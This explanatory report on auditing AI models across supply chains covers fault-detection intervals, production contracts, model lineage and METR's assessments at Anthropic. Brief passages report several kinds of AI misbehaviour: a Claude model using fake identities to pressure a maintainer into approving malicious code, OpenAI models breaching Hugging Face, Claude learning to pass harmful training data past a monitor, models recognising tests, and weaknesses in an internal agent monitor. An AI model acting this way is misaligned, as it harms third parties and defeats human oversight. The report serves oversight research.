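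On 26 March, an update introduced a memory bug. When a user came back after more than an hour away, the program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and staff use of the product all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

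On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude's system prompt to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later investigated complaints with a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction on 20 April.

The broader evaluations would have caught the length limit if Anthropic had run them before release, and it now plans to do so for every change to the system prompt. Running them more often would have exposed the memory bug only if at least one test had paused for an hour, as real users do.

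### How often a test would have to run

Each fault's duration limits the chance that a scheduled test would catch it. If tests run at fixed intervals and a fault can begin on any day, the chance that a test runs during the fault is the fault's duration divided by the interval, up to 100%.

| Fault | Approximate days in service | Test every six months | Monthly test | Weekly test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
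| GPT-4o: sycophancy | 5 | 3% | 17% | 71% |
| Claude: routing error, from start to first fix | 30 | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude: routing error after 29 August | 6 | 3% | 20% | 86% |
| Claude: stray characters in Sonnet 4 | 8 | 4% | 27% | 100% |
| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | 34 | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Code: memory bug | 15 | 8% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Code: length limit | 4 | 2% | 13% | 57% |

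These are upper limits, because a test run during a fault detects it only if it measures the right thing with enough prompts. A daily test would have run during all of these faults. The EU Code's six-monthly reports would probably have missed each of them, and an annual audit like the one in Illinois would have been even less likely to coincide with one.

The list is also biased towards faults that users noticed. People soon complain about flattery or foreign characters, but they may never notice a small rise in wrong doses or a weaker refusal that only an attacker would encounter. Unnoticed faults could last much longer, so infrequent tests have a better chance of finding them.

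Some changes come from people who have no authority to make them. Chauvin and colleagues mention three occasions in 2025 when xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Employees who make unauthorized changes won't file a notice of material change, so the company needs software that constantly compares the live settings with the approved ones.

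Slower audits can still examine how a company responds to faults. OpenAI and Anthropic published lists of promised improvements after their faults, and an annual auditor with access to internal records could check whether the companies had made them. The auditor could also measure how long user complaints took to reach someone who could act on them. This took several weeks at Anthropic in August 2025, and a quicker response might have limited the damage more than adding another benchmark would have.

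## Evaluation along the supply chain, from developer to deployer

A developer's test result is useful to a hospital only if it still holds after the host, the software firm and the hospital have each added something to the model. Findings about the past, such as which data the developer used in training, stay true whatever anyone does later. Failures also tend to persist. If testers got past the model's refusals in March, attackers can probably do the same to the hospital's product unless someone has fixed the weakness or added a filter. Suppliers mostly show buyers passing results, which are less likely to hold because any later change could invalidate them.

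### How effects cascade

Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) that audits miss faults that arise between components. They use the term "cascade" for a sequence in which one component's output becomes another's input and effects build up along the chain. Their example is a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels the situation a crisis, and a language model writes a reply based on that label. The employee's moment of stress is then on file as a high-priority case with a formal report.

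If components failed independently, a firm could calculate the reliability of the whole chain from separate tests of each component. Five components that each handle 99% of letters correctly would together get about 95% right (0.99⁵). In a cascade, the true figure could be higher, because one component may catch another's mistakes, or lower, because the letter may be wrong even when every component works as intended.

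That could happen at the hospital as follows:

1. To prevent misuse, the host adds a filter that removes details of opioid drugs from documents.
2. The filter deletes a patient's morphine dose before the model reads the record.
3. The software firm's prompt tells the model never to state a dose that is missing from the record, so the model leaves morphine out of the letter.
4. The firm's formatting program deletes the empty line, and the doctor sees a tidy letter with no visible gap.

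The host can show that its filter removes what it should, and the developer can show that the model invented nothing. The firm's dose test could catch the error only if it counts missing doses and runs through the live host with the filter on. Even then, the firm would know that morphine was missing but not why.

Neumann and Singh say that tests of finished products in general can detect an effect without revealing its source. Tests of foundation models have a different weakness, which is that researchers usually vary only one component at a time, such as the system prompt or the degree of compression, so they don't see how changes combine. AI agents add to the difficulty because they can choose their tools as they work, so the supply chain may differ from one request to the next.

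Neumann and Singh's argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment or estimate of how often cascades cause harm. Testing every combination is impractical, since ten components with two settings each can combine in 1,024 ways. It takes fewer tests to check the whole product as the hospital uses it and, after a failure, replace one component at a time until the failure disappears. The firm would need a log of what each component received and produced. It can't log the host's filter, so its contract should require the host to report what the filter removes.

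### Tests by the companies that build on a model

Chishti and colleagues want companies that build on a hosted model to test each update themselves before adopting it. The developer's release notes describe general improvements, while the company needs to know whether its own product will still work. Software teams already run automatic checks before updating ordinary components, which usually come with version numbers and service agreements. But the developer of a hosted language model doesn't specify exactly how the model will behave, so the company has to write its own specification.

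This specification, called a **production contract**, is a set of rules with measurable thresholds, not a legal agreement with the supplier. The company then sorts its tests into **risk categories** and scores each category separately, so that a serious failure is visible even when the average is good. A **compatibility gate** blocks the update if any category misses its threshold. For a programming assistant, Chishti and colleagues suggest a pass rate above 95% for database code, 100% for correct formatting and no security violations. After a failure, the company can rewrite its prompts, change its workflow or fall back on another model, then repeat the tests.

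The hospital's software firm might have categories for doses, hidden instructions and file formats. A new version that wrote better prose but omitted more doses would then fail, regardless of its average score.

Chishti and colleagues tried the method on 25 programming prompts covering authentication, data validation and structured output such as JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. They ran each prompt three to five times on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6, and collected the answers by hand through Anthropic's web interface.

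Database and authentication code stayed mostly stable, but output on the JSON tasks varied more. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing items, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. On a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced JSON anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result because of security concerns. An empty result could break a program that expected data, even if a careful programmer might prefer it.

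Chishti and colleagues call the trial exploratory and admit several limits:

- They wrote the prompts by hand around failures they expected, so they don't know how much of the models' behaviour the prompts covered.
- They set the thresholds by intuition.
- Some prompts passed in one run and failed in the next, and they don't know how many runs are enough.
- The web interface shows no fixed version identifier, so they couldn't tell whether a change came from new weights, a new safety policy, the serving software or chance.

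The trial also mixes model updates with switches between products. Moving from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 resembles an update, but customers choose whether to move from Haiku to Opus. A firm that uses the API, without the chatbot's system prompt, might also get different results.

A company can calculate how often a threshold will block a good model or pass a bad one. Suppose a category has eight prompts and the company runs each five times. A threshold of more than 95% correct allows one failure in the 40 answers. If the answers are independent, it would block a model that is right 99% of the time in about 6% of trials, and pass one that is right only 90% of the time in about 8%. This may be good enough for checking file formats, but ruling out rare and dangerous dosing errors would take thousands of test letters.

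A gate can block an update only while the old version is still available. If the host changes the model behind an alias, the gate can only detect problems after the change. Once the developer retires the old version, the firm has to fix the problem, find another model or switch the product off.

### What companies need to tell one another

The software firm can't test an update it hasn't heard about, and the developer can't repair a fault that nobody reports.

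| Information | Who sends it | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a new version or setting | Developer and host to the firm; firm to the hospital | Repeat the tests that the change affects |
| Test results, with the exact configuration | Developer to the firm; firm to the hospital | See which conditions nobody has tested |
| Known limits and unsuitable uses | Developer to the firm; firm to the hospital | Avoid those uses or add safeguards |
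| Incidents and near misses | Hospital to the firm; firm to the developer or host | Find the cause and warn other customers |
| Actual uses | Hospital to the firm; firm to the developer | Test what people really do with the product |

The EU's AI Act covers part of the downward flow by requiring developers to document a foundation model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build products on it, and to keep the documents up to date. The Act's list of minimum contents includes intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats and some information about the training data, but not evaluation results. The developer must give these documents to the software firm, so the hospital still depends on the firm to pass on the relevant information.

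An inventory of components, which software companies call a bill of materials, would fill some of the gaps. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends listing every filter with its version and settings, the retrieval system, the serving software, and every tool the model can use. If the host had shared such a list, the software firm would have seen the new opioid filter and known to repeat its dose test.

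The coalition also recommends cryptographic signatures for weights, which let a recipient check that a file is exactly the one the developer signed. It wants tamper-proof records of evaluation methods and results, because an attacker could get a malicious model approved by using a test that nobody can reproduce. These controls mainly protect against tampering. A model with a valid signature can still be unsafe, and a complete inventory doesn't show how the components behave together.

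Auditors can use the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) to check a company's records. The guidelines cover companies that fine-tune models as well as those that train foundation models, so they could apply to both the developer and the software firm. The auditor confirms that the company has an independent audit at least once a year and after significant changes, and that its policies define what triggers an audit, such as an update, retraining or a shift in use.

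The auditor also obtains a list of every model the company developed or modified during the period and compares it with training logs and deployment records, which should reveal any model the company left off. Other checks cover whether the company documented changes since the previous version and retested models after repairs. These records help the hospital only if the company sends them on.

Reports travel up the chain less reliably. The EU Code's deadlines for reporting an incident start only when the developer learns of it. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk products apply, organisations that use those products will have to tell the supplier about serious incidents, but the hospital's letter-writer probably doesn't count as high-risk.

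Patient confidentiality is a further obstacle. The hospital and the firm could partly overcome it by inventing a patient record that reproduces the error. If the developer's original model makes the same mistake on it, the firm can send the case to the developer. If only the fine-tuned version does, the firm probably caused the fault and should fix it. The hospital could also send the firm a monthly count of requests by ward and purpose, which would show that staff had started using the product to answer patients' questions without disclosing any patient's data.

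### How models descend from one another

An inventory should name the model that a product uses and that model's ancestors. On public repositories, this ancestry can be long and poorly documented. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. The tree for one IBM model, Granite 3.1, contains 146 descendants and spans five generations.

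Documentation gets thinner along the supply chain. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card, which describes its uses, performance and risks, is on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. They also found that about 30% of derived models have cards whose wording suggests automatic generation. A short card can be adequate if it links to the parent's, but the parent's test results don't cover the later training.

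A developer's limits on use can also disappear in a single generation, when a derived model is released under a different licence. The licence changed in about 15% of some 320,000 pairs of parent and derived models, usually to a less restrictive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the terms. When models derived from Gemma switch licences, they most often adopt Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rules. These switches may breach the original licence.

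Studies disagree about how many models have a card. Laufer and colleagues count 67%, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that more than 60% have none. This may be partly because Laufer and colleagues counted cards as short as 11 characters. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) cites an analysis of 63,000 models in which only 30.2% named their base model. A card may also contain little about safety. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 60% listed unsuitable uses.

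Nobody verifies the parent model that an uploader names, so *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) looks for evidence of parentage in the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the tool samples the same positions in two models and measures how similar the weights are. A compressed copy of one Mistral model scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, which takes about two minutes.

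In a trial on 15 models with well-documented ancestry, the tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, and it raised no false alarms on 107 other pairs. Thirteen cases are too few to prove that the tool is highly reliable, since one that missed a fifth of all parents would still identify 13 out of 13 about 5% of the time. Bin Adil and Aamir also warn that people can deliberately disguise a model's ancestry.

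This method cannot detect distilled models because they imitate another model's answers without inheriting its weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers a whole family tree but assumes that no intermediate model is missing, which is often false when companies keep their fine-tuned versions private.

A model's ancestry is still useful to an auditor. If researchers find a backdoor in a base model, its family tree shows which descendants to test first and whom to warn, but not whether a given descendant still has the backdoor, because later training may have removed it.

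### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can't silently change a copy that the software firm keeps on its own servers. The firm can use a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, to confirm that the copy hasn't changed, and an auditor can repeat the same test years later.

The file has this stability, but monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues suggests that not every service offering the model does. The firm therefore needs to run the model itself or monitor the service that hosts it.

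If a developer discovers that a new jailbreak works on a model others have already downloaded, it can publish a corrected version but can't withdraw the old copies or even find out who has them. It also can't force other companies to use its filters. The AI Act's duty to provide documentation doesn't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk, so a firm that downloads an exempt model may get only a model card.

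Safeguards in a model's weights can be cheap to remove. According to a congressional report covered in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), it cost an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of the newest open-weight model by Zhipu, a Chinese developer, from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published that report on 20 November. They found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Bot Mutiny cites the report's figure that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository.

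Downloads are a rough guide to use, because a single copy can serve millions of people or may run only on a researcher's laptop. Case studies are more informative. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One supports an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that is embedded in a larger system could take six months.

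Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one, so sales figures would not reveal these uses. Customers may also not know that a product relies on a Chinese model. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public found out only after an independent developer identified the base model.

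The evidence about the three companies' own use is fairly strong, because they supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. But three companies can't represent the whole economy, and the chairmen want the United States to build its own alternatives. The evidence also shows that recalling a base model with a serious fault would be hard, because its developer would have no customer list to work from and DoorDash might need half a year to replace one affected model.

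Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report recommends an AI bill of materials, a standard for tracing where models come from, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. A bill of materials would be useful for models from any country, since a customer of Cursor or of the hospital's software firm has the same need to know which faults to look out for.

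### Who could audit a downloadable model

| Link | Who could audit it | What they could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Government institutes, universities and other skilled outsiders | Dangerous abilities, with safeguards on and off | Training data and the developer's decisions |
| Public derivatives | The repository's operator or outside researchers | Ancestry, and whether refusals survived | Private and distilled models |
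| Host | Customers or an outside auditor | Whether the service matches the published weights | Changes that affect only a few requests |
| Private modification | An auditor with access to the modifier's systems | The fine-tuned model, prompts and tools | Versions that the modifier conceals |
| Finished product | The deployer's own safety staff or a specialist regulator | Errors in real use | Which component caused them |

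Published weights are the easiest part of the supply chain to audit because outsiders don't need the developer's permission. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has already identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. Auditors should assume that attackers will remove a model's safeguards, and so remove them before measuring its dangerous abilities. The result will stay valid longer than a refusal rate, which anyone with a few thousand dollars may be able to change. It can still go out of date if someone trains the model further or gives it better tools.

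The private modification is the hardest link for outsiders to examine. A government test of the base model wouldn't reveal how the software firm's training on discharge letters had changed it, and the firm has no commercial reason to invite scrutiny unless a customer or regulator insists. Before signing a contract, the hospital could require the firm to name the base model, keep a copy of every version it deploys, and let an independent auditor test those copies. One hospital may be too small a customer to get such terms, but several buying together would have more influence and could share test results for any version and configuration they all use.

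## Audits carried out so far, and their cost

Few of the audits that researchers have designed had taken place before 2026. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of frontier AI as of December 2025, they found one-off assessments, most of them by evaluators with no more access than an ordinary customer. Companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risks. During 2026, several companies let a few evaluators examine internal systems and records, which provides some evidence of what evaluators can find with such access and how much labour the work takes.

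### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this took about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

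METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The figures are fairly good evidence that progress has sped up, but much weaker evidence for the size of the increase.

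If models really improve twice as fast as they used to, an audit every six months now leaves as much change unexamined as an annual audit did before.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know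 roughly what is missing.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. METR disclosed that the check was dropped, so readers can at least take that into account.

### The August risk report

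Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR had also read a private version of the report, which was less certain than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of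 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

A difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, so the indicator couldn't show whether Anthropic was above or below two. Readers of the public report couldn't tell how close the figure was to two. This is a good reason to give auditors access to internal documents, since no test through an API would have revealed the difference between the two versions.

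METR (2026) had already reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them. METR saw some evidence that wasn't in the report but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

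These reviews are among the closest existing examples of a repeated audit, and METR's access improved over time. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. However, METR published its review of the August report 113 days after 15 July. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so a developer could have replaced the models by the time such a review came out.

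### Shorter visits to other companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over one month, METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. The companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days in total on site at OpenAI to review the incident. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they concentrated on one week in July and did not cover earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's investigation and repairs.

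The researchers could therefore help explain what had happened, but couldn't tell whether OpenAI had fixed it. In a separate three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected production, but that METR hasn't verified this. A return visit to repeat the successful attacks would probably take much less time than the original exercise and would show whether the patches worked.

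### Government testing

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models before release, with the developers' cooperation. Brundage and colleagues report that a small but growing number of projects with government institutes have included deeper access, such as to internal documents or a model's written reasoning. The UK institute and Anthropic have also tried secure hardware that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

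Some government tests take place after release or cover several versions of a model, but not on a fixed schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American centre's parent body, assessed the ability of Zhipu's open-weight model to carry out cyberattacks. During a UK institute test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code, and this incident led to further testing in Britain.

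The institute later replayed the scenario, as it describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Using the same scenario for each model makes the comparison useful, but evaluators still can't fully separate better behaviour from better recognition of tests. This problem will get worse if an evaluator keeps reusing a scenario that has become public.

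Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public supervision. They doubt that governments could do it themselves, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to match the pace of private companies.

### A certificate with quarterly retests

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sets standards for insuring AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. It combines the certificate with a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants check a company's controls for areas such as security and privacy. Technical testers also examine the agent and retest it every quarter.

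Unlike the one-off assessments, this arrangement repeats its tests every quarter. A lasting change would go at most three months before the next test, and about six and a half weeks on average. The tests would usually miss short faults. GPT-4o's sycophancy lasted about five days, so a quarterly test would have had about a 5% chance of running during it. The chance would have been 37% for Claude Code's lower reasoning effort, which lasted about 34 days. A company would therefore still need its own monitoring between retests, and extra tests when it changes the agent's model or tools.

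Insurance could give companies a reason to pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues cite an AIUC proposal under which businesses that choose audited models would get better insurance terms. Two of the paper's co-authors work for AIUC. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to want honest tests, but its incentive is weaker if the policy excludes the most expensive harms.

### Scores for the companies' own policies

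Auditors often check a company against its own safety framework, so the commitments in these frameworks matter. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially without new research.

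One criterion is how often a company re-evaluates its models, and the policy of waiting for a jump in capability before re-evaluating scored only 10%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero.

These scores involve judgement and measure only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. But vague wording makes auditing harder whatever the company does. A company that promises to pause development "as appropriate" can hardly break that promise. The auditor in Illinois, who must check whether a developer has followed its framework, could truthfully report full compliance with a policy that requires very little. Companies have also weakened some commitments in later versions of their frameworks without a clear justification, so an auditor should compare each version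 with the previous one.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who visited OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies rarely make structured claims about safety that outsiders could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. For that risk, publishing the evidence so that other researchers can dispute it may currently be more useful than an auditor's verdict.

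### The price of repeated audits

Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost of an audit at each of their assurance levels, from limited (AAL-1) to very high (AAL-4), but they call the estimates loose and very uncertain. For a developer that makes ten changes a year that might be material, the table compares the cost of a full audit after every change with the cost of a full audit after only two of them.

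| Level | One audit | Ten audits a year | Two audits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000–$600,000 | $3 million–$6 million | $600,000–$1.2 million |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | $10 million or more | $2 million or more |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year for continuous access | Same annual price | Same annual price |

The two-audit figures leave out the cost of deciding that the other eight changes don't need a full audit. If each decision cost $25,000 in auditor time (an invented figure), that would add $200,000 a year, and the developer would still keep most of the savings.

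At AAL-2, the developer saves at least $8 million by calling eight of the ten changes immaterial, which is a strong reason not to let it decide alone which changes are material.

A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue could afford ten AAL-2 audits, which would cost $10 million, or 0.5% of its revenue. The same bill would ruin a firm with $20 million in revenue, and even ten AAL-1 audits would cost that firm at least 15% of its revenue. The hospital's software firm could afford to repeat a few tests after each change, but probably not a full audit of this kind.

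Time is a tighter limit than money for the largest developers. If an AAL-2 audit takes two months, ten would take 20 months one after another, so several would have to run at once, with the same safety staff answering all the auditors. A continuous engagement could avoid much of this repetition and, at $5 million a year, would cost less than six separate AAL-2 audits. But continuous access of this depth belongs to AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues consider very difficult today, and AAL-4 is infeasible. For now, a cheaper arrangement would be one broad audit a year, with narrower reviews of the most important changes.

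### How many auditors this would take

There seems to be no reliable count of qualified AI auditors, partly because there is no agreed standard for who qualifies. METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the demand. It took two and a half people 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. If each of the 12 companies with a published framework had ten assessments of that size a year, they would require about 70 full-time specialists, assuming each works 46 weeks a year. Two assessments per company a year would require about 14.

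METR studied only one question. An audit that also covered misuse, security and other risks might take five times as much work. Auditing every company ten times would then take about 360 specialists in total, or about 70 if each were audited twice.

Auditors would also need a wide range of skills. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Many suitable people used to work for the developers and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar these people from leading an audit of their former employer, but would let them advise on narrow technical questions if they disclose the shares.

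The same few organisations also serve many clients. METR has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, works with the UK institute, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Sharing them gives more clients access to scarce expertise, but a mistake in one organisation's methods could affect assessments of most of the industry.

### The cost of computing

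Computing is probably a small part of the cost of most audits. Grading thousands of short answers every week costs less than $1,000 a year at the prices Li reports. Long agent tasks cost more because the model may run for hours. A hypothetical evaluator who gives an agent 200 tasks, runs each five times and pays $20 per run would spend $20,000 to test one version and $200,000 to test ten, which is still less than the low estimate for a single AAL-1 audit.

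METR's assessments don't show what evaluators would pay for tokens, because the companies supply them free of charge. Brundage and colleagues expect automation and shared equipment to lower the cost of audits over time. They also expect auditors to need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the savings.

### How much of the work AI can do

Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review a draft report of the company's own risk assessment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model was given access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and was asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began with a disclosure that a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's assessment.

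This shows that a model can do such a review quickly, but not that it does it well. An auditor could test how well by planting known omissions in a draft and counting how many the model catches. The August report would also be a good test, because a competent reviewer with both the public and private versions should notice that "not yet by a factor of 2" conveyed more certainty than the company had.

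Independence is harder to automate. A rival's model wouldn't have the same conflict of interest, but Anthropic would be reluctant to show a competitor its internal messages. An auditor might instead run an open-weight model on Anthropic's premises, though that model would be a weaker reviewer. With any model, the auditor also has to consider deliberate evasion. In the experiment by Balcells Obeso and colleagues, Claude learned to write harmful training data that passed an automated monitor, so a company that could practise against an AI auditor might learn what the auditor misses.

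AI is most useful where a human can check the result. A model could compare each new configuration with the approved one, search thousands of incident records, or rerun old tests and list what changed. METR used most of its free tokens at Anthropic for data analysis. Chiodo says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people. A model can read a million documents, but it can't so easily replace interviews, where an auditor may learn about a decision that nobody wrote down.

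### Who pays the auditor

Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and METR took none from OpenAI for the incident review. This removes one source of pressure, but a free service from a small nonprofit can't easily grow to cover every developer. Commercial auditors can grow by charging the companies they audit, as financial auditors do. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

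In other fields, a client usually threatens an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Continuous auditing makes those limits harder to meet. A developer that buys ten AAL-2 audits a year would pay at least $10 million, so its auditor would need total fees of about $67 million to $100 million to stay within them, compared with $13 million to $20 million for two audits a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for frontier AI because there are so few clients.

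An auditor may still soften a report in the hope of next year's contract, even under rules like the one in Illinois, which forbids fees that depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the industry to make progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors dependent on the companies they audit. One solution would be for developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to assign the auditors, so that developers would have no contract to withhold.

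### Who chooses the auditor and controls access

Anthropic chose METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It also set out its own test of independence, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and unable to act without the company's permission. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. During the autumn assessment, one team member had been in talks with Anthropic about a job and had declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

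METR's published findings answer part of the criticism. METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that the company might have crossed a threshold it had publicly said it was below. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish either finding. But METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Outsiders also can't see which questions an evaluator decided not to ask, so published criticism can't fully prove independence.

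Closer access risks making evaluators less independent. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with staff find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Moving evaluators between companies every year or so would reduce the social pressure, but only a law or a binding contract could stop a company from ending their access.

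The models may also treat insiders differently. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason more critically when the user appeared to work for an AI company, although the effects were small on average. An evaluator who uses an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than customers get. Running some of the tests through ordinary customer accounts would reveal any difference.

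### Who controls publication

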